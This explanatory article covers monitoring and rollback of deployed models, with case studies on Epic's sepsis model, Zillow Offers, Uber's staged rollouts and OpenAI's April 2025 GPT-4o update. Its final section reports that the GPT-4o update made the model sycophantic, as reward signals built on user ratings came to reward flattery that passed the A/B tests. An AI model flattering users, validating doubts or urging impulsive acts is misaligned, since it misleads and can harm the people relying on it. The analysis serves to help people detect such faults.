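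In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees and lets each hospital adjust it using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At some sites, the old version could therefore reach the accuracy Epic had originally reported, at least under this study's definition of sepsis.

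False alarms remain common. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, roughly double the share for the old version. The score needed to catch 60% was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The test also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients met the definition within an hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on the scores at that stage.

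Epic told the researchers that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### When treatment changes the labels

When early antibiotics prevent sepsis, a correct alert looks like a false alarm, as with the warnings of low blood pressure. Treatment can also make a false alarm look correct. The 2026 validation used a standard definition called Sepsis-3, under which a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. The researchers counted an infection as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient's kidneys are failing for some other reason, and an alert leads a cautious doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient now meets the definition of sepsis. A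 patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats would not count as a case.

These two errors can cancel out. Imagine 100 alerts, 20 of them for patients who would develop sepsis without early treatment. Antibiotics prevent eight of those cases, but eight other patients who never had sepsis are recorded as having it because of precautionary orders. The records still show 20 cases, so a hospital monitoring the alert's accuracy would see nothing unusual. But a model retrained on these records would learn to ignore patients like the eight whose sepsis was prevented and to flag patients like the eight who never had it.

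Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced the labels in their 2026 study and inflated the model's accuracy. They were somewhat reassured because sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new version arrived. Stable rates make a large overall effect less likely, but they would also result if the two errors cancelled out.

A hospital can avoid the problem with a shadow deployment, in which the software calculates scores that nobody sees, so clinicians' decisions cannot depend on them. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this for new sites. The four health systems could not run both versions silently because their staff depended on the alerts. A pause like Michigan's provides another opportunity, if the software keeps calculating scores while the alerts are off.

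### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device may need to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change, which can include an update that counters drift. A *predetermined change control plan* allows the FDA to review changes in advance. In the plan, the maker states what it intends to change, how it will develop and test each change, and what the risks are. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without a new application.

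The FDA announced its final guidance for AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some changes still require a new submission.

For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow its maker to retrain it every year on each hospital's records. Before release, the new version would have to rank recent patients by sepsis risk at least as well as the old one and stay below a fixed number of alerts per 100 patients. If it failed either test, the hospital would keep the old version.

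Such a plan could help with slow drift, but it would have been little use in April 2020, when the hospital needed to stop the alerts before anyone could build and test an update. The plan's accuracy test would also depend on labels that treatment may have distorted.

### Monitoring by the FDA in late 2026

A change control plan governs updates, so it does not by itself reveal when an unchanged model starts to fail. The FDA had not finished a framework for detecting such failures by early December 2026. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalising that draft among the agency's priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect changes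 over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). In August 2026 it released a discussion paper that also covers monitoring after sale, but only for devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

The most direct step came on December 3, 2026, when ECRI, a nonprofit that promotes safe healthcare, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use (ECRI, 2026). In November it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the framework, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

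It is unclear whether this work will cover the Epic model. The FDA's programme concerns medical devices, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the agency has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can review for themselves. Epic says that customers have "complete transparency" into its sepsis model, which would support lighter oversight. But the Michigan researchers considered the model opaque because it is proprietary, and a busy nurse would struggle to check how it turned a patient's record into a score.

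For now, hospitals have to do much of the monitoring themselves. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker has urged them to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Michigan already had a committee with that authority when its nurses began to complain.

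## Zillow Offers: closing a business that depended on price forecasts

Michigan's hospital stopped the false alarms by switching off its sepsis alerts. Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, could not end its losses as easily when its price forecasts failed in 2021, because it had already bought thousands of houses based on them.

Zillow Offers began in 2018. Owners asked for a cash offer, and if they accepted, Zillow bought their houses, repaired them and put them up for sale, a practice known as *iBuying*. Zillow already published the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a house's current value, but an iBuyer has to predict what the house will sell for after repairs. In Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the business had needed accurate forecasts three to six months ahead. An algorithm and a team of pricing analysts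 originally set the offers, according to the case summary in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), an order by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit by Zillow's investors.

Zillow hoped to make money by handling a large number of sales, without betting on prices. It aimed to keep its average result within 200 basis points (two percentage points) of breaking even. On a $400,000 house, about the average price of the houses it sold in late 2021, that meant a gain or loss of no more than $8,000.

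Errors in pricing individual houses partly cancel out, since underpaying for one offsets overpaying for another. They don't cancel completely because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. An error in forecasting the whole market is worse because it affects every house at once.

### How an error becomes a loss

Zillow could check a price forecast only when the house sold, and it kept buying houses in the meantime. Suppose a company buys 500 houses a week and takes 20 weeks to repair and sell each one. By the time the first sale shows that the forecasts were too high, the company has bought 10,000 houses. If it overpaid by $20,000 on each, it has lost $200 million, even if it stops buying that day. Halving either the purchase rate or the label delay (the time between the forecast and the sale) would halve the loss.

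Zillow's purchases were also accelerating. According to the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), Zillow bought 1,856 houses in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third, or about 745 a week. It sold only 3,032 that quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021), so it had no sale prices to check most of its recent forecasts against. The houses that did sell had probably benefited from the rapid price rises earlier in the year, which would have made Zillow's offers look safer than they were.

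Zillow had billions of dollars at stake, according to its quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q*. Between the end of 2020 and September 30, 2021, its inventory grew from $491 million to $3.76 billion, and borrowing under its credit facilities roughly quadrupled to $2.67 billion.

Signed contracts added to Zillow's exposure. When it closed the programme, it held about 9,800 houses and had another 8,200 under contract, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by RISMedia (2021). It had stopped making new offers two weeks earlier, but it still expected its stock of houses to grow until the end of the year.

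### The closure

On October 18, 2021, Zillow announced that it would buy no more houses that year beyond those already under contract, and blamed a backlog of repairs. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the company was trying to sell about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day, Zillow announced that it was closing Zillow Offers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

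On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it had reduced the book value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet finished buying. It also planned to cut a quarter of its workforce, about 2,000 people according to The Real Deal (2022).

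The $304 million loss was a forecast, because Zillow compares what it has spent on its houses with their estimated selling price, minus selling costs, as finance chief Allen Parker explained on the earnings call. This let the company recognise a loss before the houses sold and so detect the problem in less than the full label delay, but it relied on the same kind of estimate that had just failed.

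Swanson's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down* quotes a letter to shareholders in which Barton and Parker wrote that prices had been both above and below their forecasts by much more than they had "modeled as possible". Zillow had made an average profit of 576 basis points in the second quarter and expected a loss of 500 to 700 basis points in the fourth.

### Warnings before the houses sold

The second-quarter profit of 576 basis points was already a warning, because it was nearly three times the upper limit Zillow had set for itself. A house that sells for far more than expected is evidence of a bad forecast, just like one that sells for less. Zillow could have slowed down in response, but in the following quarter it bought more houses than ever.

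The share of owners who accept an offer is another early signal, available within days. If far more owners accept than the company planned for, its offers are probably too generous. Inman (2021) quotes an unnamed employee in southern California who said Zillow was buying 74% of the houses whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. That figure is hard to reconcile with Zillow's statement that only about 10% of serious sellers accepted. The employee may have been describing one region or a later stage of the process, so the 74% figure is weak evidence of how generous the offers were.

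Asking prices were a further warning sign, visible before the houses sold. In September, Zillow listed a record number of houses at the lowest markups since November 2018, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Zillow Home-Flipping Algorithm Outbid Buyers, Now Faces Selling Houses At a Loss*.

### Four explanations

Barton blamed an extraordinary market. Annual growth in US home values rose from under 4% in February 2020 to more than 13% in May 2021, according to testimony to Congress based on Zillow's own index (Tucker (2021), in *J. Tucker Testimony*). Fortune (2021) points out that both Zillow and CoreLogic, a property data company, predicted falling prices at the start of the pandemic, just before a record rise. But prices did not crash in the autumn of 2021, and Parker said they were still rising, only much more slowly. Barton also told an analyst that Zillow could solve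 its forecasting problems "in most markets, for sure", which suggests he did not think the market was impossible to forecast.

Parker's account suggests that the forecasts adjusted too slowly. They lagged when price growth accelerated in the first half of the year, and growth then slowed sharply in the second half. BloombergQuint also reports that the models underestimated prices early in 2021, so Zillow's offers were too low to buy many houses. This is concept drift, because a house with the same rooms in the same street was worth more each month. If a model assumes that last quarter's growth of 5% will continue and prices then rise by only 2%, the company overpays by about 3%, which exceeds Zillow's two-point limit even though prices never fell.

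Zillow's investors blame deliberate decisions by its managers. Their complaint draws on interviews with former staff and on *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parker and Putzier (2021). The investors allege that in spring 2021 Zillow began "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its larger rival Opendoor. Software automatically added up to 7% to the prices that analysts had suggested. Employees complained that Zillow was paying too much, but managers largely ignored them or replied that the model was working as intended. BloombergQuint reports that Zillow had also cut back human checks on its offers to send them out faster.

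The timing fits, since purchases doubled in the second quarter and more than doubled again in the third. Parker confirmed on the earnings call that Zillow had decided after its first-quarter results to buy homes faster. The company had earlier publicly credited the growth to better pricing models and strong demand.

An automatic addition can make sense while the forecasts are too low. If they are 5% below the right price, adding 7% leads to an overpayment of about 2%. But if the market slows and the forecasts become 3% too high, the same addition leads to an overpayment of about 10%, so someone has to notice the change and remove the addition.

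In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal to stop the lawsuit from proceeding as a class action (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). About three weeks later, Zillow agreed to settle the lawsuit for $212.5 million, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). No trial has tested the investors' allegations, and the settlement does not establish whether they are true.

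The remaining explanation, which Zillow gave in October, is that it lacked the capacity to repair houses. Parker said the company had overestimated how quickly it could expand. Its house-selling division took in $1.2 billion in the third quarter, although it had expected at least $1.4 billion. The investors argue that Zillow caused much of the backlog by cutting contractors' pay and the amount of work on each job, which led many contractors to turn the work down.

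A backlog makes houses more expensive to hold and lengthens the label delay, but it does not make a company overpay for them. Zillow's backlog also eased fairly quickly. In the fourth quarter, the company completed 39% more renovations than in the third and sold 8,353 houses, well above the roughly 5,000 it had expected (Zillow, 2022).

All four causes could have contributed, and Zillow's accounts cannot show how much of the loss came from each. They record an overpriced house the same way whether the algorithm or an automatic addition set the price. But the decision to buy faster probably made the loss much larger. If Zillow had kept buying at its first-quarter pace, the same overpayment per house in the third quarter would have affected about a fifth as many houses.

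### What Opendoor did

The market slowdown alone evidently did not force every iBuyer to close, since Opendoor faced it too and continued to buy houses. Opendoor bought 15,181 houses in the third quarter, 79% more than in the second, and forecast further growth, according to RISMedia (2021). Zillow's purchases rose by 154% over the same period.

However, Opendoor's results did not yet show that its forecasts were better. It sold just under 6,000 houses that quarter, so it too was buying more than twice as many as it sold. It would not know for months whether it had paid the right prices for the houses it had not yet sold.

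### Why Zillow did not roll back or retrain

Rolling back to an earlier forecasting model would have helped little, because the models from early 2021 had produced offers that were too low while prices were accelerating. If the investors' account is right, Zillow could have lowered its new offers by rolling back the automatic additions. But after any rollback, Zillow would still have owned the houses it had already bought and owed the money it had borrowed to buy them.

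Zillow could pause buying houses without closing the programme, and it had done so before. Its annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*) describes how it stopped buying in the first half of 2020 because of COVID-19 and later rebuilt its stock. Zillow paused again in October 2021, but this time it went on to close the programme.

Retraining more often might have helped the model adjust to the slowdown sooner, since Zillow had recent prices from other people's sales as well as its own. But a forecast for six months ahead takes six months to check, however often the company retrains. Barton said Zillow could have adjusted its models and continued, but that it would be naive to assume there would be no more shocks.

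Barton's test was whether Zillow could have "enough confidence to put our own capital at risk". Zillow held $3.76 billion of houses, so each percentage point of forecast error shared across all of them cost it about $38 million. Zillow could afford that with $3.2 billion in cash and investments. But Barton believed iBuying would be competitive only at a much larger scale, and talked about a business 10 or 20 times the size.

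If its stock of houses grew in proportion, a business 20 times as large would hold about $75 billion of them. A 6% error, the middle of the range Zillow expected for the fourth quarter, would then cost $4.5 billion, more than all the company's cash and investments. A larger iBuyer might sell its houses faster and hold fewer, but the calculation shows why Zillow did not think fixing the forecasts in most markets would be enough. The errors would have had to be small enough for the company to survive even its worst quarter.

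Zillow also had a profitable business to protect. In the third quarter, its websites and advertising earned $130 million before tax, while the house-buying division lost $422 million. Barton added that the programme disappointed the roughly 90% of serious sellers who did not accept an offer.

Zillow kept the Zestimate, the free home value estimate on its website. According to the annual report, half of the estimates for homes not for sale were off by more than 7.26%. That error may be acceptable when Zillow does not have to buy the house at the estimated price.

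Winding down took several quarters. Houses sold for more than Zillow had forecast in November, so it reduced their value by only $93 million in the fourth quarter, compared with the $240 million or more it had predicted. The houses it sold that quarter still lost an average of $24,738 each before interest, and the division lost $881 million before tax over the year. The higher resale prices meant that Zillow's estimates had been too low, too high and too low again within a year. They could also suggest that it closed the programme too hastily, but the company told shareholders that it was even more confident in its decision to leave.

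## Uber's staged rollouts: catching a bad model before everyone has it

Zillow had bought thousands of houses before it learned that its forecasts were wrong. Uber, the ride-hailing and delivery company, has much less at stake in each prediction, such as how soon a car will arrive, and can often check the result within the hour. It can also try a new model on a few customers before the rest depend on it. But Uber's October 2025 post, *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, warns that even a small regression can have widespread effects within minutes. The post reports more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. Salhab (2026), in *Geospatial AI at Scale*, puts the 2026 figure above 45 million.

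Thousands of models run on Michelangelo, Uber's shared machine-learning platform, and engineers retrain many of them daily or weekly. In the first half of 2025, Uber added a series of safety checks that begin with a model's training data and continue through its rollout to full traffic.

### Checks before release

The first checks are on data, where many of Uber's model failures begin. Engineers must mark missing values as missing rather than fill them in with a number, because if a driver's missing rating is stored as 0, a model might treat it as a terrible rating. The platform also checks for inputs whose type or distribution has changed.

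An input can also differ between training and live use. Uber's *Driving innovation at scale* describes a language setting that appeared as "en-US" in the training data and "en" in the live system. The models kept running but silently got worse. Uber now records the exact values that live models receive and trains on those, which cut mismatches in key inputs from over 10% to zero.

After training, the platform produces a standard report on the model's data quality, most influential inputs and test results. Reviewers use it to decide whether the model is ready. Engineers also run the model on past production data to look for regressions that don't show up in overall averages.

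The next stage is shadow deployment, in which the platform logs the old and new models' predictions for the same live requests. In 2021, Uber reported that a shadow run usually lasts days or weeks and can cover all requests or a sample. The system can pause shadow models when capacity runs short, so a shadow run may miss the busiest hours.

Uber's automatic version of the shadow run mainly checks whether the new model's predictions have drifted. A model retrained to replace a stale one should give different answers, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. For arrival times, engineers can compare both models' predictions with the actual arrival. Prices are harder to check because the customer saw only the old model's price, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted the new one.

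Shared systems can distort the comparison too. Google warns that if both models use the same cache, the copied requests can make the cache look more effective than it is. The new model may then seem faster than it would be on its own.

By October 2025, shadow testing covered more than 75% of Uber's critical online use cases, and the company planned to reach 100% by the end of the year. In its internal safety score, Uber also gives teams full credit for shadow testing if they run their own experiments on business results, such as the share of customers who book. These experiments expose customers to the new model, so a high score does not guarantee that the model was shadow tested first.

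### From a small share to full traffic

A model that passes these checks receives a small share of live traffic. If error rates, response times or processor load exceed a set limit, the platform automatically returns traffic to the last version known to be good.

Uber does not publish its stage sizes or limits. Google advises starting with a very small canary and judging it on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages are larger, so operators can use measures that vary more by chance.

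Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and a new version fails on 20% of them. If it takes ten minutes to notice the problem and roll back, a canary release that receives 1% of traffic will have handled about 70 requests and failed on about 14. A full release would have failed on about 1,400. Because the old version rarely fails, 14 failures in 70 requests leave little doubt that the new version is worse.

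Google recommends perhaps a dozen measures at most. Each needs a definition of acceptable behaviour, and if the definitions are too strict, operators ignore or disable the canary. A canary run in a quiet hour would miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Google also strongly advises against overlapping canaries because their effects are hard to separate, so a team that releases every day cannot run each version's canary for a week.

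### How small a fall a canary can detect

A slight fall in the quality of answers takes much longer to detect than a crash. Suppose people rate 60% of the old version's answers as good but only 57% of the new version's, a drop about as large as one that affected Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which is called the test's *power*.

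The canary's results are compared with those of a *control group*, which stays on the old version. If the control group is much larger, the number of rated canary answers needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the old share of good answers and d is the fall. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Here n is 7.84 × 0.24 / 0.0009, or about 2,100. If the two groups are the same size, chance affects both equally and each needs about 4,200 ratings.

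With a million requests a day, a 1% canary handles 10,000. If people rate 1% of those answers, the operator gets 100 ratings a day and has to wait 21 days.

| Good answers fall from 60% to | Ratings needed | Time at 100 ratings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 50 | half a day |
| 50% | about 190 | 2 days |
| 57% | about 2,100 | 21 days |
| 59% | about 18,800 | 188 days |

A 10% canary would detect the three-point fall in a little over two days. It would expose about 230,000 requests to the worse version, only slightly more than the 1% canary's 210,000, because the test needs roughly the same number of ratings either way. Starting at 1% still helps because a severe fault does a tenth of the damage while the operator reacts. Once the crash checks have passed, widening the canary saves weeks. Rating ten times as many of the 1% canary's answers would be as quick and expose far fewer requests,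 but someone would have to supply those ratings.

In an older Uber post about new app features, one measure averaged about 0.8. The company needed at least 18,000 users, in both groups combined, to be 90% confident that a feature had not caused a regression of more than 3%.

### Why hourly checks cause false alarms

The calculation above assumes the operator tests the results once, at the end, but few operators will wait 21 days without looking. There are few ratings in the first days, so the difference between the groups swings widely by chance. If the operator tests every hour and rolls back at the first significant result, one unlucky hour is enough to reject a good version. With ten evenly spaced tests, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. With hourly tests over 21 days, 504 in all, it rises to close to 50%.

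*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports the same problem in 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect. Running a conventional test after every ten respondents severely inflated the false alarm rate.

Many companies use Bayesian software, which reports the probability that one version is better. Spotify warns that stopping a test as soon as this probability passes a threshold causes just as many false alarms when the software assumes nothing in advance about the size of the difference, as is usual.

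Even the intended false-alarm rate of 5% would be a problem for Uber, which runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month. If each job led to a canary and none of the new models had a fault, that rate would cause more than 1,000 needless rollbacks a month.

A *sequential test* keeps the false-alarm rate below a set limit no matter how often the operator checks the results. One kind keeps a running score. Suppose the canary and the control group receive equal traffic, and the operator wants to know whether the new version fails twice as often as the old one. The score starts at 1 and changes after each failure in either group.

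Half the failures should come from the canary if the versions are equally good, and two-thirds should if the new version fails twice as often. Each canary failure therefore multiplies the score by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and each control failure multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. The operator rolls back if the score reaches 20.

When the versions are equally good, the two multipliers average 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. If the new version fails twice as often as the old one, the score reaches 20 after 50 to 60 failures on average. If every failure comes from the canary, 11 are enough.

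Failures also rise and fall with traffic over the day. Lindon and Malek developed sequential tests for error counts, and these tests remain valid when the failure rate changes in this way. In the example, an evening rush causes more failures in both groups but does not change the odds that the next failure comes from the canary.

In Netflix's simulations, the sequential tests raised no false alarms. They also caught two real faults after about 65 and 11 seconds, instead of 30 minutes or more. Detection was slower on rarely used devices, which supply less data.

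Medical researchers have used sequential tests in clinical trials for over 70 years, according to Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)*. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) adapted these tests for the dashboards that companies use to monitor their experiments. However, sequential tests generally need more data than a single final test to detect a small fall with the same power. The best sequential test depends on how the data arrive. Spotify receives data in batches and uses a type of test designed for medical studies that also received it in batches, as its *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains.

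Uber uses a sequential test, which protects against false alarms, to decide whether to withdraw new app features automatically. In its post on model safety, Uber mentions only limits on measures such as errors and response times, so it is unclear whether its model rollouts have the same protection.

### When automatic rollback is safe

Automatic rollback requires a working version to return to. Uber bundles each model with the files it needs to run and makes a test prediction before accepting the package. A central store lists which models should be live, and the servers regularly check this list and load or remove models to match. Returning to an earlier model can then be as simple as changing an entry in the list, provided the old package still exists.

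Restoring a model's old weights may not be enough to undo a bad release. Suppose a model was trained on data with the language setting "en", and engineers change the live setting to "en-US" when they release its successor. If the platform restores only the old weights, the old model will receive a value it has never seen. The rollback also has to restore any thresholds the application uses and the code that prepares the inputs. Uber has found that a new release of its prediction server can change a model's behaviour too, so operators need a record of which server version each model ran on. Amazon prepares for a rollback before every deployment, while there is still time to find such conflicts.

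Uber's platform automatically retires a model after it has gone unused for a period chosen by its owners. The previous version goes unused as soon as a rollout succeeds, so this period has to be longer than the slowest fault takes to appear. Otherwise, the platform could retire the old version before it is needed for a rollback.

Automatic rollback can also repeatedly withdraw and release the same version. Suppose a system withdraws a new version when responses take more than 200 milliseconds and releases it again when they take less. The new version takes 205 milliseconds and the old one 190. After the rollback, response times fall below the limit, so the system releases the new version, which is too slow again. Users keep switching between models until someone intervenes. A simple remedy is to block a withdrawn version until an engineer has fixed or cleared it.

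Blocking one version does not help if the next has the same fault. If a broken data feed spoils every day's retraining, the platform may release and withdraw a different bad model each day. The system should therefore pause all releases after repeated rollbacks. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, warns against deploying in rapid succession without a soak period.

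If an evening rush slows every server, a system that checks only the canary's response times will withdraw a good model even though the old one is just as slow. Comparing the canary with the control group avoids this mistake, but Google points out that a bad canary can harm the control group when they share infrastructure. Both may then slow down together, and the comparison will look normal. Google therefore recommends fixed limits as well. If both groups exceed them, the safest response is probably to stop the rollout and call an engineer.

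### Monitoring after the rollout

Once a model has full traffic, Uber's monitoring system, Hue, tracks its speed, its inputs and the distribution and calibration of its predictions. Engineers can compare live inputs with the training data and break the results down by region. Hue can raise alerts automatically and, in high-risk cases, block a model's release. Uber reports that it now detects regressions within hours, whereas they used to last for days.

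Uber says it monitors prediction quality during a rollout, but the triggers it lists for automatic rollback are errors, response times and processor load. A model that quickly returned a wrong price would not set off any of these, so the prediction monitoring has to catch that kind of fault.

Uber's safety score combines four measures of coverage:

- the share of live models that engineers have evaluated in the past 30 days
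- the share of deployments that went through a shadow run
- the share of the machine-learning code that automated tests cover
- the share of live models with active performance monitoring and alerts

By mid-2025, more than 75% of critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level, which the post does not define. These figures show how widely Uber has adopted its safeguards, but they are weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because Uber has not published how many bad models they stopped or how many good ones they rejected.

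### Faults that a canary misses

Rare harms may not occur in a small canary. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests, a canary that handles 10,000 requests a day will produce one every ten days on average. If people rate only 1% of answers, they will rate a dangerous one about every 1,000 days. At full traffic of a million requests a day, the model would give ten dangerous answers a day. Operators have to look for such faults with targeted evaluations before release.

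Some effects of a new model may not appear until after the rollout ends. A pricing model might raise income this week while making customers a little less likely to return next month. An operator can measure this by keeping a small group of customers on the old version for several months, but most customers will have the new one before the results are in.

In a marketplace such as Uber's, the canary and control groups can also affect each other. If a new model sends more drivers to riders in the canary group, riders in the control group will wait longer. The new model will look better than it is, and part of its advantage will disappear once everyone has it.

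An overall average can hide **a fault that affects only one group**. Suppose a fault affects 10% of users and cuts their share of good answers from 60% to 30%. The overall share falls by three points, which takes 21 days to detect in the earlier example. Looking at the affected users separately, the operator needs only about 20 ratings, which arrive in two days. But the operator has to choose the right group, and checking many groups produces more false alarms. If the fault occurs only on one type of chip and none of the canary's machines use it, the canary will not reveal the fault, however large the sample.

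A harmful change can improve a canary's results if users like it. In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, and the results favoured a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. A larger test would have measured their preference more precisely without revealing the harm.

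## GPT-4o in April 2025: a behaviour change that passed its tests

The version of GPT-4o that did well in OpenAI's A/B test reached all ChatGPT users on Friday, April 25, 2025. By the following Monday, OpenAI was withdrawing it. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a detailed account published on May 2, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the rollback.

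### How the training came to reward flattery

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers trained the model further on good example answers and then used *reinforcement learning*. In this method, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the engineers choose and how they weight them.

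The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

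Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Which answer gets the higher total reward depends on how much weight the ratings carry.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
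|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If the weight starts at 20% and two changes each add ten percentage points, the honest answer still scores higher with either change alone. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more common. Engineers can't test every combination in advance, since even ten optional changes can be combined in 1,023 ways. They have to catch such interactions by testing the finished model.

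Ratings also arrive too early to capture some harms. A user might give a thumbs-up within seconds to an answer that encourages them to quit their job, and regret the decision months later. In its first post, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should be a better guide, but the labels take longer to arrive.

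### What each check showed

OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which test a model before any users see it. These covered abilities such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance and personality, and the results were generally good, including those for behaviour. However, none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

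A basic test for sycophancy would not have been hard to design. An evaluator could show both the old and new versions the same weak essay many times, describing it as the user's own work in half the trials and a stranger's in the rest. If the new version raised its marks more than the old version did when the essay was described as the user's own, it would have become more sycophantic.

Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not explicitly flag it. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

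The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to help cause harm. A sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. It had some evaluations for deception and for *hallucinations* (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block releases. The update presumably passed the safety checks, because OpenAI runs them before starting an A/B test.

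The small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. But training had already rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so a good score in the test could mean that the model had learned to please people, whether or not its answers had improved.

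### Should the testers have prevailed?

The update had good results, but some testers had a vague sense that something was wrong with it. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Commenting on OpenAI's post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

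OpenAI's decision had some merit, because the testers had not identified a specific fault and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But the metrics were not evidence against the testers' doubts, because none of them measured sycophancy.

Another invented example shows how much weight such doubts might deserve. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates have a behavioural fault that the metrics don't cover. Testers feel uneasy about 60 of the faulty updates and 180 of the 900 sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy therefore has a 60 in 240, or 25%, chance of being faulty.

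Now suppose the fault is flattery, which users like. If 90% of the faulty updates do well in an A/B test but only half of the sound ones do, 54 faulty and 90 sound updates will make testers uneasy but still do well in the test. The chance that such an update is faulty rises to 37.5%, so good A/B results should make the operator more worried. That risk might not justify cancelling an update, but it would justify a few days' delay while the testers worked out what was bothering them.

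### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's software gives the model with each conversation. A full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o began on Monday, April 28 and took about 24 hours. Detecting the fault took about three days, and restoring normal service took up to two more.

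The rollout took only about a day, so everyone had the new version before the problem became clear. A soak period at 10% of traffic would have exposed far fewer people, provided that the smaller group produced the same warning signs. The users in the A/B test did not produce them, and OpenAI's posts do not explain why the wider release revealed what the test had missed. One possible reason is that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't let users explain what is wrong with an answer, as they can in a written complaint.

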